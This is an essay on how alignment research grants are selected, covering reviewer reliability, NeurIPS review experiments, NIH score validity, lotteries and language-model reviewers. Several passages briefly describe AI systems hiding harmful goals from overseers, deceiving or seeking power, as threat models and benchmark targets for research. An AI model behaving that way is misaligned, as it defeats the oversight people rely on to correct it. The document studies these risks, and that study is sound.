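# Choosing which AI alignment research to fund: peer review, program officers and partial lotteries

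## Who decides on research grants, and why alignment is a hard case

A research grant is money that a funder gives to a researcher or team for a stated project, usually over a few years. Public funders, such as national research councils and government institutes, mostly award grants through competitions. Researchers submit proposals, other researchers judge them, and the funder pays for as many as its budget allows. AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human oversight, is a fairly new subject for such competitions. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, opened an international fund for it in July 2025, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

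Alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving them, so it is unusually important who decides on grants and at what stage of the competition.

### One proposal, from call to award

Suppose a university researcher wants two years of salary and computing time to study whether a language model's written reasoning matches the computation behind its answer. The details vary by funder, but an ordinary grant competition would go roughly as follows.

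The funder's staff first publish a call, which sets the subject, the size of the grants and the criteria. The call can favour some topics over others before anyone reads a proposal. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a request for technical AI safety proposals from a large private foundation, listed 21 research areas. Staff starred their favourites and marked others with a dagger, promising "a high bar" for proposals in those areas.

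Staff then check that her university is eligible, the budget adds up and the project fits the call. Most of this is clerical, but deciding whether the project fits takes judgment. If staff reject the proposal for poor fit, usually no researcher in her field ever sees it.

If she passes, staff send the proposal to a few outside specialists, who each write a report and give a score. No single reviewer decides the outcome, but the person who picks the reviewers can influence it considerably, because in a divided field one qualified reviewer may give a proposal a high score and another, equally qualified, a low one.

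The peer review panel, a group of researchers who score proposals and recommend which to fund, then meets. Typically one or two members have read her proposal closely. They present it along with the external reports, the others ask questions, and the panel settles on a score. Staff rank the proposals by score and count down the list until the money runs out, at a point called the funding line. Its position depends on the budget, which the funder's management fixed long before, and on how much the proposals above hers cost. If there is money for twenty projects and she ranks twenty-second, she gets nothing, even if the gap between her score and the twentieth is much smaller than the usual disagreement between reviewers.

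Formally, the panel only recommends. The funder makes the award through a director, a board or a program officer, an employee who manages a portfolio of grants and may recommend or decide awards. The panel in effect decides if the funder nearly always approves its list, but it is closer to an adviser if the program officer may pass over higher-ranked proposals or fund one that the panel disliked.

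A partial lottery is a third way to decide, besides panels and program officers. Reviewers still screen the proposals, and the funder then draws at random from some of those that pass, often the ones near the funding line, called the lottery band. Our applicant at rank twenty-two would go into the draw with the proposals just above and below her. All three methods leave the early steps much as they were, so the people who write the call and choose the reviewers keep their influence.

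### The pre-paradigm period

Each arrangement also needs somebody who can tell a sound proposal from an unsound one, if only to screen the entries for a lottery. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), gave reasons to think that this ability depends on the state of the field. For Kuhn, a paradigm is a scientific achievement that a community accepts for a time as the foundation for its further work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists three uses of a paradigm: it suggests new puzzles, suggests ways of solving them, and serves as the standard for judging a proposed solution. A reviewer in a mature field relies on that standard all the time, mostly without noticing.

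A field has no such standard before its first paradigm. Kuhn's main example is optics before Newton. Some schools took light to be particles given off by bodies, others a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others an interaction of the medium with something the eye emits. Each school stressed the phenomena that its own theory explained best. Writers chose their supporting experiments fairly freely, since there was "no standard set of methods or of phenomena" that everyone had to address. They argued with rival schools as much as they investigated light.

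Research on electricity in the early eighteenth century looked similar. One group of experimenters treated attraction and the generation of charge by friction as fundamental, explained repulsion away as a kind of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction for as long as it could. Another group considered electricity a fluid and started with conduction. If a grant panel had existed in 1740, a proposal on conduction would have gone to reviewers who sincerely regarded conduction as a side issue (the analogy is not Kuhn's).

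On Kuhn's account, a pre-paradigm period ends when one school solves a problem so impressively that members of the other schools join it. Theorists who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did most to make his theory the paradigm, although the theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn insisted that the people in the rival schools were scientists who made real discoveries. Calling a field pre-paradigm means that its researchers lack consensus and implies little about their competence.

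### Does the description fit alignment?

Many alignment researchers consider their field pre-paradigmatic. Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents and goals are), defines the word on its page *Pre-paradigmatic* as the absence of generally agreed concepts, theories and methods, and notes that people often apply it to alignment as a whole. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the field similarly without using the word. It presents alignment as many research directions "tied together by a shared goal, as opposed to a shared methodology", but counts this diversity as a strength because the directions can complement each other.

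Others in the field object to the word "pre-paradigmatic". Some say that it circulates mainly among researchers close to the effective altruism and rationalist communities, and that much alignment work follows the ordinary methods of machine learning, with a large research community behind it. They also worry that if donors announce that they want pre-paradigmatic research, grantees have a reason never to settle on a paradigm.

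The label can also go out of date. In 2011 *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* called the whole of artificial intelligence "a field without a paradigm" and criticised researchers for choosing their favourite methods first and then declaring important whatever questions those methods could address. That would be an odd description of machine learning today, where groups routinely compare results on common benchmarks. Some parts of alignment may be changing in the same way and others not, and knowing this is probably more useful to a funder than knowing whether the label fits the whole field.

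### Two agendas that would mark each other down

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes several ideals that researchers call alignment. One is that a system reliably does what its developers and users want. Another, called takeover avoidance, is to prevent a future system from competently pursuing goals contrary to human interests and hiding those goals until nobody can stop it.

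A funder might receive two proposals. The first is for a training method that makes language models hallucinate less (state fewer falsehoods as fact). The second is for theoretical work on what it means for a system to have a goal, so that researchers could someday check what goals a very capable system has.

A reviewer who cares about takeover has two reasons to score the first project low. One is that developers may well fix hallucination anyway as they make models more capable. Open Philanthropy used this reasoning in its call. In the section on jailbreaks and unintended misbehaviour, it asked for cases where a model competently pursues a bad goal, and ruled out cases where the model merely hallucinates or makes a mistake. The stronger reason is that a model that makes fewer mistakes is more competent, and if its goals are bad, greater competence may help it deceive the people who oversee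 it. In this reviewer's view, the project could therefore do harm even if it succeeds.

A reviewer who works on reliability will find no experiment on an existing system in the second proposal, and no result that would show the project had failed. The threat it addresses may also look speculative. Jha and colleagues cite prominent critics whose descriptions of takeover concerns range from "hypothetical" to "nonsense". Even a careful, fair-minded reviewer can score the proposal low on feasibility and importance.

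Jha and colleagues argue mainly from concepts, so they don't show how common such clashes are. They leave it to future experiments to test whether reducing hallucination in fact raises the abilities that a scheming model would need. They also grant that some work serves several ideals at once, such as filtering dangerous or biased material out of training data, and both of our reviewers might score that highly. They do cite a 2025 citation analysis in which researchers on AI ethics and on AI safety mostly cited their own side, and they recommend that conferences recruit separate reviewers for separate subareas. A funder could do the same, but somebody would then have to divide the budget between the subareas, and the disagreement would return at that step, probably for a program officer to settle.

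### Where measurement has arrived

Part of the field now has targets that anyone can check. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported on AI agents that looked for training methods against ten specified failures, among them deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief), hallucination and power seeking. For each failure they assembled three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

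closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If an untrained model scores 0.4, the trained one 0.7, and the maximum is 1, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a large gain on one benchmark could not make up for no gain on another. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

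The comparison with human researchers may interest funders most. Twenty-eight researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures, had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method did better on all seven. Anthropic, which made the model that drove the agents, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct comparison. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure somewhat overstates their performance because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

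Still, for three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The proposals were short and came from experienced people, and trials showed which ones were weak. Each trial took about half an hour of training on a single processor, so a funder could plausibly test proposals of this kind instead of asking a panel to guess which will work.

This is not true of all alignment research. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is the important condition here. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended work whose quality is hard to judge. Their examples are scalable oversight (finding ways to supervise AI work that people cannot easily check themselves) and getting a model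 to report what it knows. Theoretical work on the nature of goals is also open-ended and hard to judge.

Alignment research is hard to evaluate, and a shortage of benchmarks is only part of the reason. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp research tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers have to study stand-ins, such as weaker models and artificial tests, and then judge how far the results apply to the dangerous system. The paper also lists choosing between research directions, which is what grant panels do, among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

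The ten benchmark suites do not settle the disagreement between our two reviewers either. They cover both hallucination and power seeking, and progress on each is measurable, but the scores cannot be used to decide which of the two deserves the money.

### Two ways to be wrong

A selection procedure can fund weak work or reject work that would have mattered. Science has made both mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point to fields that refused well-supported ideas and to others that spent great effort on unproductive ones. They cite physicists who held on to the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium of light waves, without supporting evidence.

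Funders can at least look for the first mistake, funding a weak project, because a grant either produces reports and papers or visibly fails to, and somebody at the funder has to account for the money. In fuzzy areas even this check is uncertain, since a weak project may produce papers that look fine to people who share its assumptions.

Funders rarely find out about the second mistake, rejecting a good proposal. The AI Security Institute and its partners made 60 awards from more than 800 applications in the Alignment Project's first round, so they will see results from fewer than one application in thirteen. A rejected researcher may drop the idea, change it beyond recognition, or find money elsewhere. If she finds money and succeeds, the mistake becomes visible, but it has done little more than delay the work. If she drops the idea, the loss may be large, but nobody can observe it. Few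 people at a funder have reason to look for such losses, either. A program officer may have to explain a failed grant to a minister or a newspaper, but hardly ever has to explain a rejection to anyone except the applicant.

The harm from wrongly rejecting a proposal also depends on whether someone else has the same idea. At least two investigators developed the Leyden jar independently in the 1740s, so a funder who turned one of them away would have lost very little. Nobody knows how many alignment proposals contain ideas that someone else would also develop.

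## How far reviewers agree, and how many reviews a proposal needs

A funder can find out whether a second set of reviewers would have rejected the same proposals, though it cannot see what those proposals would have achieved. This matters a good deal to an applicant ranked just below the funding line, say twenty-second. If other reviewers might have ranked her anywhere from tenth to fortieth, her rank is weak evidence about her proposal.

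### Reliability, and what averaging does to it

Reliability is how far different reviewers, or different panels, give the same proposal the same score. Researchers usually measure it with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals. The rest comes from everything else, such as a harsh reviewer, a tired one, or one who dislikes the method. In symbols,

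r = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance between proposals and E is the variance among reviewers of the same proposal. At r = 1 reviewers always agree. At r = 0, one reviewer's score is no help in guessing another's. Under the usual assumptions, as Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out, r is also the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal.

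Most funders average several reviews. With k independent reviews, the reviewer variance in the average shrinks to E/k while V stays as it was. Putting E/k in place of E and rearranging gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single review has a reliability of 0.2, two reviews together have a reliability of 0.4/1.2, or 0.33. The table continues the calculation and also shows the share of winning proposals that would win again if a second, equally large set of reviewers scored all the proposals, which may be easier to interpret. This share assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that one proposal in five is funded, so pure chance would give 20%.

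| Reviews per proposal | Reliability of the average | Winners that would win again |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 58% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 65% |

The gains shrink quickly. The second review adds 0.13 to the reliability and the tenth adds 0.02.

Reviewers can agree with each other and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that both choose papers by counting the references. The committees would agree perfectly but make poor choices.

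### Reliability at real funders

The figure of 0.2 is fairly realistic. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 at the Foundation Dam, a health charity, to 0.29 at the Norwegian Cancer Society. Earlier studies, which Erosheva and colleagues tabulate, mostly fall in or near this range: 0.26 for 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, about 0.16 at the Australian Research Council, and 0.18 to 0.37 for 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

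The Norwegian funders averaged three to five reviews per application, which gave their average scores a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. They would need 8 to 14 reviews per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good", though Erosheva and colleagues use a rule of thumb that counts anything above 0.6 as good. A funder would probably learn more from estimating how many of its winning proposals would win again if re-reviewed than from applying either threshold.

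Hesselberg and colleagues give little reason to expect that training reviewers instead would help much. Stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and correcting every reviewer's scores for harshness or leniency would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement was specific to the pairing of reviewer and application. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to bring more improvement, but only in small steps.

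*Applicants as reviewers* describes how one foundation obtained about ten reviews per proposal by having applicants review each other. Each reviewer wrote between four and five reviews. In the foundation's ordinary process, two panellists read each shortlisted proposal. If a single review had a reliability of 0.2 in both processes, the combined reliability would be 0.71 with ten reviews and 0.33 with two. However, reviewers from outside the discipline may be less reliable than that, and applicants have an interest in how their rivals do. NSF has instead cut the number of reviews to two, as a later section discusses.

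### The same proposal before two panels

The Spearman-Brown formula applies to averages of independent scores, but members of real panels also discuss proposals. A more direct test is to have the same proposals judged twice. Cole, Cole and Simon did this with NSF proposals in 1981, using new reviewers. Graves, Barnett and Clarke studied the question in 2011 using the scores panel members had given 2,705 Australian applications.

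Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council later duplicated 60 applications for early-career funding and sent each to two separate panels of four. Panel members did not know which applications were duplicates. Both panels funded the same 23% of applicants and rejected the same 60%, and they disagreed on the remaining 17%. An applicant funded by one panel therefore had about a 73% chance of being funded by the other, which is much higher than the table above would suggest. With only 60 applications, the estimate is rough (the 95% interval for overall agreement runs from 73% to 92%), and the trial could not show whether the type of applicant, the type of grant or the make-up of the panels explained the higher agreement.

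The evidence closest to alignment research comes from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with 22 in common, so each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

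Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger repeat of the experiment from 2021, when the conference had grown more than fivefold. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. About half of the papers accepted by one committee (50.6%) were again rejected by the other. The calculation behind the table fits this result well. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.586, which at an acceptance rate of 22.7% predicts that 51% of accepted papers would be accepted again, compared with the 49.4% observed. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimates similar disagreement, 20–25%, at another machine learning conference, ICLR, between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. This is exploratory work by one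 researcher, and its model was somewhat too optimistic at four reviews per paper when checked against the NeurIPS experiment.

Not all of these reversals are alarming. When organisers asked the senior committee members about papers on which the committees had split, they answered 48% of the time that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

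Committees agreed less about which papers were the best, which is more worrying for a small grant fund. They marked a few papers for special presentation, 29 in one set and 25 in the other, and agreed on three. This was an 8% improvement over chance, compared with 35% for the ordinary accept-or-reject decision. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that choosing papers for presentation also depends on things other than scores, such as broad appeal, which may explain some of the gap. But the Alignment Project's first round was much more selective than NeurIPS, and its panels had to judge plans rather than completed work.

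### When all the proposals are strong

The most discouraging finding on reviewer agreement comes from a 2018 study by Pier and colleagues, in which 43 reviewers scored 25 applications that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already funded. From 83 ratings, they estimated the reliability of a single review at zero, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. Other writers have cited this as proof that peer review is completely arbitrary.

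Erosheva and colleagues object that all 25 applications had already won funding. Two people who guess heights by eye will agree quite well about a crowd in the street but badly about a basketball team, even though their guesses are just as accurate. In the formula, picking only strong proposals shrinks V, so r falls even if E stays the same. Erosheva and colleagues also show that when each proposal has only two or three reviews, the standard estimation method can return exactly zero even when the true value is higher.

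They then looked at complete pools, using 72 applications reviewed through the American Institute of Biological Sciences and a random sample of 2,076 from NIH. The reliability of a single review was 0.37 in the first pool and 0.34 in the second, and averaging three reviews raised it to 0.64 and 0.61. When they kept only about the top 70% of proposals, the estimates dropped to roughly zero.

The objection is right, but the drop to zero overstates it. Erosheva and colleagues ranked the proposals by the same scores they then used to measure agreement. A proposal could get into the top group because its three reviewers happened to be generous, and this kind of selection narrows the differences between average scores more than the differences in quality. In a rough calculation with bell-shaped scores and a full-pool reliability of 0.34, selecting the top half by the average of three scores reduces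 the reliability of those scores to zero. If new reviewers scored the same proposals, their reliability would be about 0.24.

Pier's reviewers were new to the applications, so this second case is the relevant one. Erosheva and colleagues place Pier's sample in roughly the top 18% of applications. For that range, the same calculation gives a reliability of about 0.21 if the original selection was as accurate as an average of three reviews, and about 0.10 if it was perfect. Only the second figure lies inside Pier's interval. The restricted range explains a large part of the zero, but perhaps not all of it. The rest could be explained if NIH's original selection was very accurate, or if strong proposals are harder to agree on for some other reason.

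Reviewers can tell weak proposals from the rest, so peer review is not arbitrary across the board. But there is fairly good evidence that they have trouble ranking good proposals, which is the harder part of a funder's job when money is short. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* gives similar evidence from biomedical review. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable in 81–82% of the poorer cases but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, and more expert pairs did no better. In the usual two-stage process, the same assigned reviewers' scores first weed out weak proposals and then guide the panel. Erosheva and colleagues doubt that this is the best way to make fine distinctions among strong proposals, and suggest a separate exercise, such as comparing proposals directly. Another response is to use the uncertainty to set a lottery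 band, which a later section explains.

### What a panel meeting adds

Many funders rely on the panel meeting to resolve disagreement between reviewers. Members usually agree more after discussion, but two papers report that it does not make the final score more reliable. Fogelholm and colleagues titled their 2012 study of medical proposals "Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review", and *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports the same result from earlier studies of larger panels.

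These findings are compatible because discussion can lead one panel to agree on an 8 and another to agree on a 5. In a 2017 study that also used funded NIH applications, Pier and colleagues linked the variability within and between panels to "score calibration talk", in which members discuss what a given score should mean. Hesselberg and colleagues add that members may defer to someone senior or to the first number they hear.

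In the NeurIPS data, author replies and reviewer discussion barely increased agreement between the two committees. Their average scores correlated at 0.575 before these steps and 0.586 afterwards.

For the same reason, a funder should be careful with figures on agreement among panel members. In a recent British data set, described below, the correlation between scores was 0.38 among panellists and 0.24 among outside reviewers. But the panellists had read the outside reviews before scoring, so some of their agreement may have come from reading the same opinions.

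One exception is the Marie Curie programme, a European Union scheme for researchers, where agreement was high both before and after the consensus meetings. A meeting can also help in ways that a reliability coefficient doesn't measure, such as letting the one member who noticed a flawed proof tell the others. But it doesn't replace additional independent reviews, and a funder that wants to know how reliable its reviews are has to record members' scores before they talk.

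### Language models as extra reviewers

If human reviews are scarce, a funder might use a language model to produce more. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,267 applications from four calls run in 2023 by two British research councils. One council funds the social sciences, and the other funds engineering and the physical sciences. The researchers ran six openly available models inside a secure system and gave them the funders' criteria. They averaged up to ten scores per application, changing the instructions slightly for each score.

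All the models scored too generously, so Thelwall and colleagues compared rankings. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, correlated at 0.19 with individual human reviewers, who correlated at 0.24 with each other. Its correlation with panellists was lower, at 0.14. If the average human score is taken as correct, the model picks the better of two proposals 57–61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

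The models in this test were given only two sections of each application, and the largest had 32 billion parameters, a modest size that suited the secure system. A stronger model with the full text may well do better.

Although 0.19 is not far from 0.24, running the model fifty times would not give a funder reliable reviews. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, but fifty runs of one model share its systematic errors. Averaging them gives a precise estimate of the score that model tends to give, with those errors included. In the British data, going from five runs to ten raised the correlation with the average reviewer only from about 0.24 to 0.26.

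Using different models may also help less than one would hope. *APRES* (2026) had models judge conference papers in a test modelled on the NeurIPS experiments. The models agreed with each other more than human committees do, especially when they came from the same family. This could mean that the models are better judges or that they make the same mistakes, and the comparison cannot show which.

A model therefore adds roughly as much as one more, somewhat weak reviewer. If each human review has a reliability of 0.24, three together have a reliability of 0.49. A fourth human review raises this to 0.56, while adding the model's score instead, with the best possible weighting, raises it to about 0.53. This assumes that the model's scores and the human scores reflect the same qualities in a proposal. If the model's scores mostly reflect fluent writing, they add less, and applicants will soon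 learn to write for the model.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest using models to flag the weakest proposals, to replace one reviewer at the first stage, or to catch cases where the human reviewers may all be wrong. They mention that La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, already uses models to identify unpromising proposals, with people checking the rejections. These checks would be important for an alignment fund because a model trained mainly on published work might mark down an approach with few publications. The British study was not designed to test for this.

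### Noise and schools of thought

In a field with competing schools, reviewers disagree partly because their schools value different work, but the analysis above treats all disagreement as noise around a right answer. The first section described a theoretical project on what it means for a system to have a goal. Suppose that reviewers who worry about AI takeover give it 8 out of 10, reviewers who work on making current systems reliable give it 3, and the funding line is at 7. Suppose also that 30% of the available reviewers belong to the takeover school.

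With two randomly chosen reviewers, there is a 9% chance that both come from the takeover school and the project gets funded. With ten, at least eight must come from that school, and the chance drops to about 0.2%. As the number of reviewers grows, the average score becomes very reliable, settling at 4.5 (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3). But no reviewer thinks the project deserves 4.5, and the average would be different if the funder's staff had recruited a different mix of reviewers.

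Cortes and Lawrence argued that if a conference committee is going to make errors, some randomness can be better than consistency, because it stops the same kind of paper from losing every time. They estimated that, after adjusting for how harsh each reviewer generally was, about half of the variation in scores came from reviewers' individual opinions. They warned organisers against trying to remove all of this variation.

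The intraclass correlation cannot distinguish noise from disagreement between schools of thought, since both add to E. Hesselberg and colleagues could not separate justified from unjustified disagreement in the Norwegian data either. They found that specialist reviewers disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, the opposite of what they had predicted. Specialists may know better which questions are contested, and may also have received the most complicated applications.

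A funder could easily test whether reviewers disagree because they work in different approaches to alignment by recording each reviewer's approach before scoring starts. If disagreement is mostly noise, two reviewers who share an approach will disagree about as much as two who don't. If it comes from their approaches, reviewers who share one will agree clearly more, and a reviewer's approach will predict her score. None of the studies in this section made this comparison for alignment proposals, so they don't show how large the effect would be.

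How a funder should handle a split score depends on why the reviewers disagree. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a study at the Academy of Finland in which averaging the scores of two sharply opposed experts served as a way to reach consensus. Averaging is sensible when two careful reviewers have misread different paragraphs. If they come from different schools, the average hides what a program officer would most want to know: that one school thinks the project excellent. In that case a funder does better to keep the two scores separate, collect several reviews from each school, and average only within each school.

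## Whether review scores predict what research achieves

Predictive validity is how well review scores predict what the funded research achieves. To measure it, the funder has to follow the projects for years after the award, whereas reliability can be measured by reviewing the same proposals twice.

Under the usual assumptions, the correlation between review scores and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. If the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.43, its correlation with an outcome could be at most 0.66, and may be far lower.

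Most of the evidence comes from NIH, which ranks each application against others that the same committee reviewed. A percentile score of 5 means only 5% of applications did as well or better, so lower scores are better.

### The dispute over NIH scores

Li and Agha (2015) followed 137,215 R01s, NIH's main grant for a single research project, funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. *Does peer review choose the best science?*, from Science in the Classroom, reprints their paper with notes.

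Grants scored one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, had 18.6% fewer citations. Reviewers might favour well-known applicants, who get cited anyway, so Li and Agha compared only grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year. They also held constant the applicant's earlier papers and citations, degrees, experience, previous NIH grants, institution, gender and ethnicity. The worse-scored grants still had 14.8% fewer citations, 7.3% fewer publications, 22.1% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year, and 14% fewer patents. Reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

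A year later Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH by then rarely funded anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained 0.8% of the variation in citations. Grants in the top two percentiles did clearly better than the rest, but scores from 3 to 20 hardly distinguished one grant from another. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% never received a citation.

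Fang and colleagues also report an area under the curve of 0.54. This is the probability that a randomly chosen successful grant had a better score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, counting ties as half. Scores that separated successes from failures perfectly would give 1, and random scores would give about 0.5.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In Fang and colleagues' data, each percentile point was associated with a difference of 9.6 citations, so two grants ten points apart would differ by about 96 on average. But citations vary far more than that between grants. In Li and Agha's full sample, the median grant had 116 citations, the mean was 291 and the standard deviation was 574. With that much variation, a difference of 96 barely helps a funder choose between two grants, even though it is easy to detect across a hundred thousand.

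It may still matter to a funder that makes many awards. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 20 and there is money for half the proposals. Funding the better half instead of a random half improves the average score by five points, which corresponds to about 48 citations per grant, or a sixth of the overall mean. This probably overstates the gain, since the top two percentiles account for some of the slope. Fang and colleagues add that citation rates rose over the decades while NIH became more selective, which would produce a correlation even if reviewers had no foresight. They could not adjust for the year of the award, but Li and Agha did, and their citation gap did not shrink.

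### Where on the scale the scores help

Li and Agha's results suggest that panels can tell very good proposals from good ones, though people often summarise this research as showing that they can only tell good proposals from poor ones. Grants with percentile scores near 0, the best possible, produced 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than grants scored near 10, enough to double the average number. Between scores of 20 and 30, the difference was 0.0004. Percentiles exaggerate this contrast somewhat. If the underlying scores follow a bell curve, the step from the 1st to the 10th percentile is about three times as large as the step from the 20th to the 30th, but that accounts for only a small part of the hundredfold difference.

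Li and Agha also found no discernible relationship between a grant's score and how many of its papers were in the bottom 20% for citations.

In *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025) suggest that panels can identify the top 2% and the underperformers, but can't distinguish among the rest. The claim about the top 2% fits the data, though Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that fame could explain it, if well-known researchers attract both high scores and citations. The claim about underperformers is harder to support. Reviewers agree with each other about weak proposals, as the previous section described, but NIH funded very few of them, so there is little evidence of what they would have achieved.

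The Alignment Project's first round funded about 7% of applications. If the pattern at NIH held there, review scores near the funding cutoff would predict very little about what the research achieves, but nobody has checked whether the pattern holds outside biomedicine.

### Results per grant and per dollar

NIH also gives better-scored projects more money, which complicates any comparison of their output. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (Lauer and colleagues, 2015) examined 6,873 new grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which had led to 62,468 articles. It counted how many of these were in the top 10% for citations among articles of the same topic, type and year. Grants with better scores produced somewhat more of these top articles, but the area under the curve was only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Those grants also had larger budgets, and the association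 disappeared when the study counted top articles per million dollars. *Percentile Ranking and Citation Impact of a Large Cohort* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study of 1,492 grants from the same institute, also found no steady relationship between scores and citations.

Li and Agha's main controls do not include grant size, so some of the advantage they found for well-scored projects may be due to larger grants.

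In 2009 an economic stimulus law gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend quickly, and NIH used part of it to fund proposals that had just missed the funding cutoff. *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 of these heart, lung and blood grants with 458 that had met the cutoff in the same year. The stimulus grants were smaller (a median of $1.03 million versus $1.87 million) and shorter (3.0 years versus 4.9). By May 2014 they had produced about six papers each, compared with 8.5 for the others. But their citation impact per million dollars was about the same (2.15 versus 2.03 on an index that adjusts for subject, article type and year).

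This is weaker evidence for funding the runners-up than it appears. Half of the regular grants ran for 4.9 years or more, so many had barely finished when the count ended and probably had more papers to come. Individual grants also varied so much that the comparison could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, studied the same stimulus across all of NIH and found the opposite result. Papers from the extra projects had 13.8% less impact per dollar. These projects were less likely to produce an article in the top 5%, but no more likely to produce nothing. Most of the gap disappeared once Park and colleagues accounted for team size, recent grant money and the institution's record of winning grants. A funder could look those up without a panel, though Li and Agha's finding suggests that a panel adds something beyond them.

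Data from other funders are inconclusive. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between review scores and citations for 227 projects funded from 2,063 applications. *Factors associated with inter-rater agreement in grant peer review* quotes the most recent literature review, which called peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

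### The proposals without outcomes

All these studies are limited because researchers can see scores for every application but results only for the funded ones. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argue in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that a correlation among funded grants is therefore not a valid test of the whole ranking. Both worked at the office that runs most NIH reviews, so they had a stake in the question, but their argument is sound.

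Their clearest example is a test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike devised for applicants to flying school. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with finishing the course, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. The narrower range of scores lowered the correlation, just as it lowered reviewers' agreement about strong proposals.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this:

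r(all) = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

Here r is the correlation among the selected cases, and u is the spread of their scores divided by the spread in the whole pool. Fang and colleagues' result corresponds to an r of about 0.09. For the top fifth of a bell curve, u is about 0.47, which gives a correlation of roughly 0.19 for all applications. This estimate is rough. Applied in reverse to Thorndike's pilots, the formula predicts a fall from 0.64 to 0.34, but the actual fall was much larger. The formula also assumes that scores and results are related in the same way among rejected proposals, and nobody has observed that relationship.

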